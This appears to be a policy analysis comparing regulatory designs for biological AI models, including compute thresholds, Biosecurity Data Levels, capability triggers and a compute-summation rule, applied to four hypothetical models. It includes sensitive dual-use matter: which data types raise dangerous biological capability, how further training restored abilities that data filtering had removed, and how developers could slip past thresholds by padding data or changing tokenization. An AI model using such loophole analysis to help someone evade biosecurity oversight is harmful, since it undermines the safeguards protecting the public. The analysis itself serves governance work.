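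EFSA's rule that adequate data override the class limit is also worth copying, with a change to how long test results remain valid. A good study of a pure chemical stays valid for decades, but a test that finds no dangerous ability in a model may stop being valid when someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to a better agent. Evidence of danger lasts longer because later safeguards don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator could therefore let a test that finds a dangerous ability override the threshold indefinitely, but let a test that finds none override it only until the next major change, when a new test would be required.

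## Which designs could make duties depend on data, and how would each treat the same models?

Rules based on training compute cover large models whatever their data contain, but every current compute threshold would miss a small model trained on restricted pathogen data. Rules based on how sensitive the data are can cover that small model. Rules based on tests of a finished model's abilities could in principle cover both kinds of model, but researchers have not agreed on such tests for specialized biological models.

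Governments, companies or researchers support five designs: one threshold for all models, a lower threshold for named domains, a two-part test for biological models, controls on the data, and triggers based on capability. A sixth, hypothetical design borrows from Seveso III, which adds up different hazards on one site.

### One number, or a lower one for named domains

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic wants Congress to adopt 10^25. A regulator can apply such a rule without looking at the training data. Its main weakness is that no known biological model comes close to 10^26. A defender can answer that the language models near the threshold are the ones that now beat human experts on biology tests, and that a separate law could cover specialized tools, but this defense works only where such a law exists.

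The 2023 executive order and the Treasury's investment rule set a lower threshold for biology, and McKernon and colleagues would extend the idea to chemical weapons, nuclear technology and cybersecurity. Critics can point out that a developer can avoid a rule for "primarily" biological models by adding text to the training data, and that the rule covers large models trained on harmless data but misses small dangerous ones. Counting only the compute used on biological data would stop developers from avoiding the rule this way. Covering a harmless model also does little damage if the developer only has to file a report, but the rule would still miss small dangerous models.

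### A two-part test for biological models

In 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, proposed that governments evaluate a narrow class of biological models before release. A model would fall into this class if it met either of two conditions:

- Its developer used very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 FLOP, on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data.
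- Its developer used less compute, but on especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread.

Surprisingly, the paper's first condition uses the general threshold from the 2023 executive order, not the order's lower one for biology. The group, many of whom work on biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University, thought that trying to control a vast swath of AI research would do more harm than good. With the threshold that high, the second condition alone would determine which models are covered for now.

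A federal agency would run the evaluations, with a presumption in favor of openness. Evaluators would check whether a model could plausibly help make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity and treatments. Some of these tests would be dangerous to run in a laboratory, so the group suggests harmless substitutes, with the passing score fixed in advance. If a model failed, the agency could limit access, for instance by requiring the developer to offer it only through an online service. The rules would apply to private companies as well as laboratories with government grants.

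The second condition is vague because it sets no minimum amount of compute and does not define "especially sensitive". A dataset also stops meeting the condition once someone publishes it widely, so a small model trained on leaked data could drop out of the class just as the danger became harder to contain. Bloomfield and colleagues would let regulators adjust the definition as technology changes. Pannu, one of the group, has since moved toward defining the class by what models can do. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), Pannu asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, define which capabilities of biological models cause concern. CAISI would review the list at least every six months.

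A model can also change after it passes an evaluation, because others can train it further. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had trained the published weights further on viruses that infect humans, though these belonged to a harmless family. To address this problem, the group would restrict access to models with serious unresolved risks and control how laboratories share the most sensitive new data.

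Others would regulate the physical step instead, arguing that a digital design harms nobody until someone builds it. Fortune (2026) reports that heads of AI companies have asked Congress for screening of DNA orders, and that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA in February 2026. Bloomfield and colleagues also want mandatory screening but do not think it is enough. No country legally required it when they wrote, and a determined person might obtain genetic material without placing a screened order. Governments could require both screening and evaluations, so the case for screening is a weak reason to reject evaluations unless screening works almost perfectly.

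### Biosecurity Data Levels

The fourth design places duties on people who produce or use certain data, whatever model they plan to train. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2025) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much each type might help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. BDLs are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

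| Level | Data, in general terms | Who may use them | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits, a stated purpose, alerts for unusual behavior |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | As above, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
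| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that are likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | As above, plus a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance | As above, with stricter identity checks and records of where data came from |

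BDL-1 covers data on what viruses are made of, and the higher levels cover data on what they do. This split reflects a judgment that cells and organisms are so complicated that a virus's behavior often can't be predicted well from its genome alone. If so, laboratory measurements that link genetic changes to behavior are scarcer and more dangerous than genomes.

In a secure research environment, approved scientists run their code on the data but cannot take the data away. Staff check results before releasing them, and would not release the weights of models trained on highly hazardous material. OpenSAFELY, a British system, already handles health records in a similar way. However, these systems have mostly served statistical research, and large AI training runs would need much more computing power.

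The rules would apply only to newly created data. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize older US research rules for relying on what results scientists "reasonably anticipated", a standard that is hard to apply consistently. Their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase, so they could have the same problem unless the Board can turn them into specific lists of virus families, measurements and quantities.

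Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. But according to the proposal itself, the researchers, who met at a conference in 2025, supported only data controls in general. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, likewise describe a general appeal to prevent misuse. Pannu says the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, also supports targeted controls.

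A Senate bill would provide part of the necessary infrastructure. According to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026), it would have a national laboratory build a single access point for biological data, with a pilot within two years and a complete system within five. Its sponsors mainly want to help American biotechnology and protect data from China. The system could support access tiers, but the published description does not mention the five levels.

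### Would controls on data work?

Experiments on Evo 2 support the basic idea. After researchers trained it further on viruses its developers had left out, the model became better at predicting other human-infecting viruses it had not seen. *From capability uplift to capability governance* notes that the National Academies treat data availability as a leading indicator of what biological AI will be able to do.

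The tiers could still be wrong, because some models use only sequences, without the laboratory measurements in the upper tiers, to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the framework if models can generalize far enough from sequences. The controls don't cover existing data, so a developer could already collect many of those sequences from public databases.

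The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that leaving data out of protein models' training was effective and selective, but that the effects did not necessarily survive later training. A developer can therefore publish a filtered model with less worry if outsiders cannot get the data needed to restore the missing ability. Controls on data may thus allow more open models, as Bloomfield and colleagues argue, although only for abilities that depend on unpublished data.

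Access rules also do little about organizations that produce their own data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that private or state-controlled datasets can leave outsiders unsure what a model can do. The proposal would bind private companies in countries that adopt it, but in the long run it depends on every country with major biological laboratories adopting similar rules.

An outbreak would be the hardest test of data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Vaccine makers were using early research on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of that research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal would lift restrictions during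 a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to decide whether to do so before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. An automatic exception, triggered for example when a country reports an unfamiliar virus, would avoid the wait but would sometimes lift restrictions unnecessarily.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger applies regardless of what went into a model. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* explains that leading developers prefer this approach because capability tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than the probability and size of a future harm.

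Many companies already have such thresholds in their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared the wording of three companies' thresholds in July 2026.

| Company | Lower biological threshold | Upper biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could be catastrophic | Significant help for threat actors such as expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond past catastrophes |
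| OpenAI | Meaningful help for "novice" actors to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the work without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

The lower thresholds sound alike but require different evidence. OpenAI's depends on what help a model gives, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so a model could cross one and not the other. Comparing a model with the tools of 2021 keeps the standard from loosening as other AI systems improve, but it can also credit a new model with abilities that people could already get elsewhere.

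None of the companies defines how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", and Anthropic found its own wording hard to use. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document that reports its safety tests, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It conceded that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" pass the upper one if "significant" help is read literally. But it added that this reading "does not map on to the safety risks" the policy is about, and that it would probably revise the text. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that Anthropic treats the wording as a "poor proxy" for the risk. The phrase is the paper's own, but it fairly describes the problem, which is that a threshold defined in words can be as poor a proxy as one defined in FLOP.

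As a precaution, Anthropic and OpenAI have also treated models as having reached their lower thresholds. Anthropic did so provisionally with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold.

In cybersecurity, how a model is treated depends even more on which company built it. In tests of a simulated attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 6. OpenAI's policy classed GPT-5.5 as "High", which brought additional safeguards. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category from its policy, so any cyber precautions for the stronger model were the company's choice.

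A law could replace these texts with one common standard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tried to derive a numerical one from expected harm and found the evidence on biology too thin. One difficulty is that an attacker has to succeed at several stages, so the chance of overall success is roughly

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

where each p is the chance of completing one of six stages after completing those before it. If every stage had an even chance, the whole attempt would succeed one time in 64, and perfect help with one stage would raise that only to one in 32. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, which matter in the early stages. They reveal much less about the later stages, where practical skill and equipment matter more.

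The lower thresholds also suit language models better than specialized models, which are more likely to help experts than novices. The upper thresholds cover help for experts, and the companies agree least about those. A law that copied today's lower thresholds could seem neutral about data but in practice apply only to models trained on text.

Supporters can reply that regulators will develop better tests only if someone has to use them, and Pannu wants Congress to fund CAISI to develop such tests for biological models. Another common objection is that tests come after the training money is spent. Hanke and colleagues propose a risk-benefit review before development begins, which would partly address this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, an editorial that describes their proposal, finds that most biosecurity rules still govern named lists of organisms and sequences.

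### Adding up compute across domains

The sixth design gives a model partial credit toward each threshold. With the executive order's two numbers, the score is

S = C_text / 10^26 + C_bio / 10^23

where C_text is the compute spent on text and other ordinary data, and C_bio the compute spent on biological sequences. The duty applies if S is at least 1. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP on text and 5 × 10^22 on biological sequences scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the rule covers it although it passes neither threshold.

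The calculation assumes that a developer can allocate compute to each domain in proportion to its share of the training tokens. This is reasonable for a dense transformer, because every token takes about the same number of operations. If the model in the example has 500 billion parameters, it was trained on about 27 trillion tokens of text and 17 billion tokens of biological sequences. The sequences make up 0.06% of the tokens but contribute more than a third of the score.

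The assumption is much weaker as a description of learning. It implies that operations used to train on English text add nothing to a model's knowledge of biology, although a model can learn a great deal of biology from research papers. The score also depends on how the developer splits the data into tokens. If the 17 billion tokens are single letters of DNA, packing six letters into each token cuts the compute for the same DNA to a sixth. The score then falls to about 0.88, even though the model still trains on every letter.

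Any model above 10^26 FLOP in total scores at least 1, so the sum covers every model that the single threshold would, but it produces more false alarms. The model in the example, with 8 × 10^25 FLOP on text, would reach a score of 1 if only one token in 4,000 were biological, a share that a developer might not notice. Regulators could copy Seveso's exemption for very small quantities and ignore biological compute below 2% of its threshold, which would exempt stray sequences but not the 17 billion tokens here.

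Measurement error could also exempt a model from the duties. The European Commission would accept an estimate 30% too low, which would lower the score of 1.3 to 0.91. A regulator would need to ask for better records when a score is near 1.

### The same four models under each design

Four hypothetical models show how the designs differ. The costs use Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices for chips.

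| Model | Training compute and data | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large general-purpose model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP on text and code | $140 million |
| Large protein model | 10^24 FLOP on public protein sequences | $700,000 |
| Small pathogen model | 10^21 FLOP on new, restricted data about how human viruses evade immunity | $700 |
| Mixed model | 8 × 10^25 FLOP on text, 5 × 10^22 on public biological sequences | $56 million |

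The single threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the domain rule adds 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences.

| Design | General-purpose | Protein | Small pathogen | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Covered | No | No | No |
| Lower threshold for biology | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| Two-part test | No | No | Probably covered | No |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | No | No | Covered through its data | No |
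| Capability trigger | Probably covered | Depends on tests | Depends on tests | Probably covered |
| Summation rule | Covered (2.0) | Covered (10) | No (0.01) | Covered (1.3) |

The two-part test probably covers the small pathogen model, but this is uncertain because nobody has set the minimum compute for its second condition. It leaves out the general-purpose model, which is trained on text and code rather than biological sequence or structure data, so a country using the test would need another rule for language models.

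Of all the designs, the data levels affect the small pathogen model earliest. Its data would probably belong in BDL-3, or in BDL-4 if they described enhanced variants of a potential pandemic virus. The laboratory would need permission before training and would have to work in a secure environment, and it might not be allowed to take the weights out. The protein model and the mixed model are not covered because the controls do not apply to existing public data, even data on viruses.

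Broader rules can cover models that don't need oversight. If the protein model's developer had removed viral proteins from its data, as was done for the downloadable version of ESM3, the domain rule and the summation rule would probably both raise a false alarm. A capability trigger could exempt that model, but only after someone had tested it.

### Costs to academic laboratories

University laboratories build many of the specialized biological models, so the costs to them could decide whether a design is workable.

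| Design | What someone must measure | Likely cost to academic laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Total compute | Almost none at 10^26 |
| Lower threshold for biology | Total compute and the biological share of the data | Reports from the few laboratories with the largest models |
| Two-part test | Compute, and how sensitive and accessible the data are | None for most; evaluation and delay for work on restricted data |
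| Biosecurity Data Levels | The type of data, who uses them and why | Paperwork before data collection; fees for secure environments at the top levels |
| Capability trigger | What the finished model can do | Testing, for every laboratory unless a filter comes first |
| Summation rule | Compute in each domain | Similar reports, plus token records for mixed datasets |

A capability trigger could cost the most. The small pathogen model takes $700 of chip time to train, and expert testing would almost certainly cost many times that. A law could limit the burden by requiring tests only for models that some cheaper measure flags, but any model the measure wrongly missed would then go untested.

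Restrictions after testing also burden researchers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, considers a proposal from NTI that would match access to a tool's risk, from no checks at the lowest of four levels to institutional oversight at the highest. A laboratory that offers its model through an online service has to host and maintain it for years. Universities also award promotion partly for open research, and it took them years to give credit for open-source software. The academic doubts that most promotion committees would value a restricted release in the same way, so a young researcher who chose the safer option might have to maintain the model and also get less credit for it.

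An online service can also let other scientists use a model without having the hardware to run it. For the data levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform, with user fees helping to support it. Without the federal funding, large companies could afford to work with the most sensitive data, but small laboratories might not, even for vaccine research.
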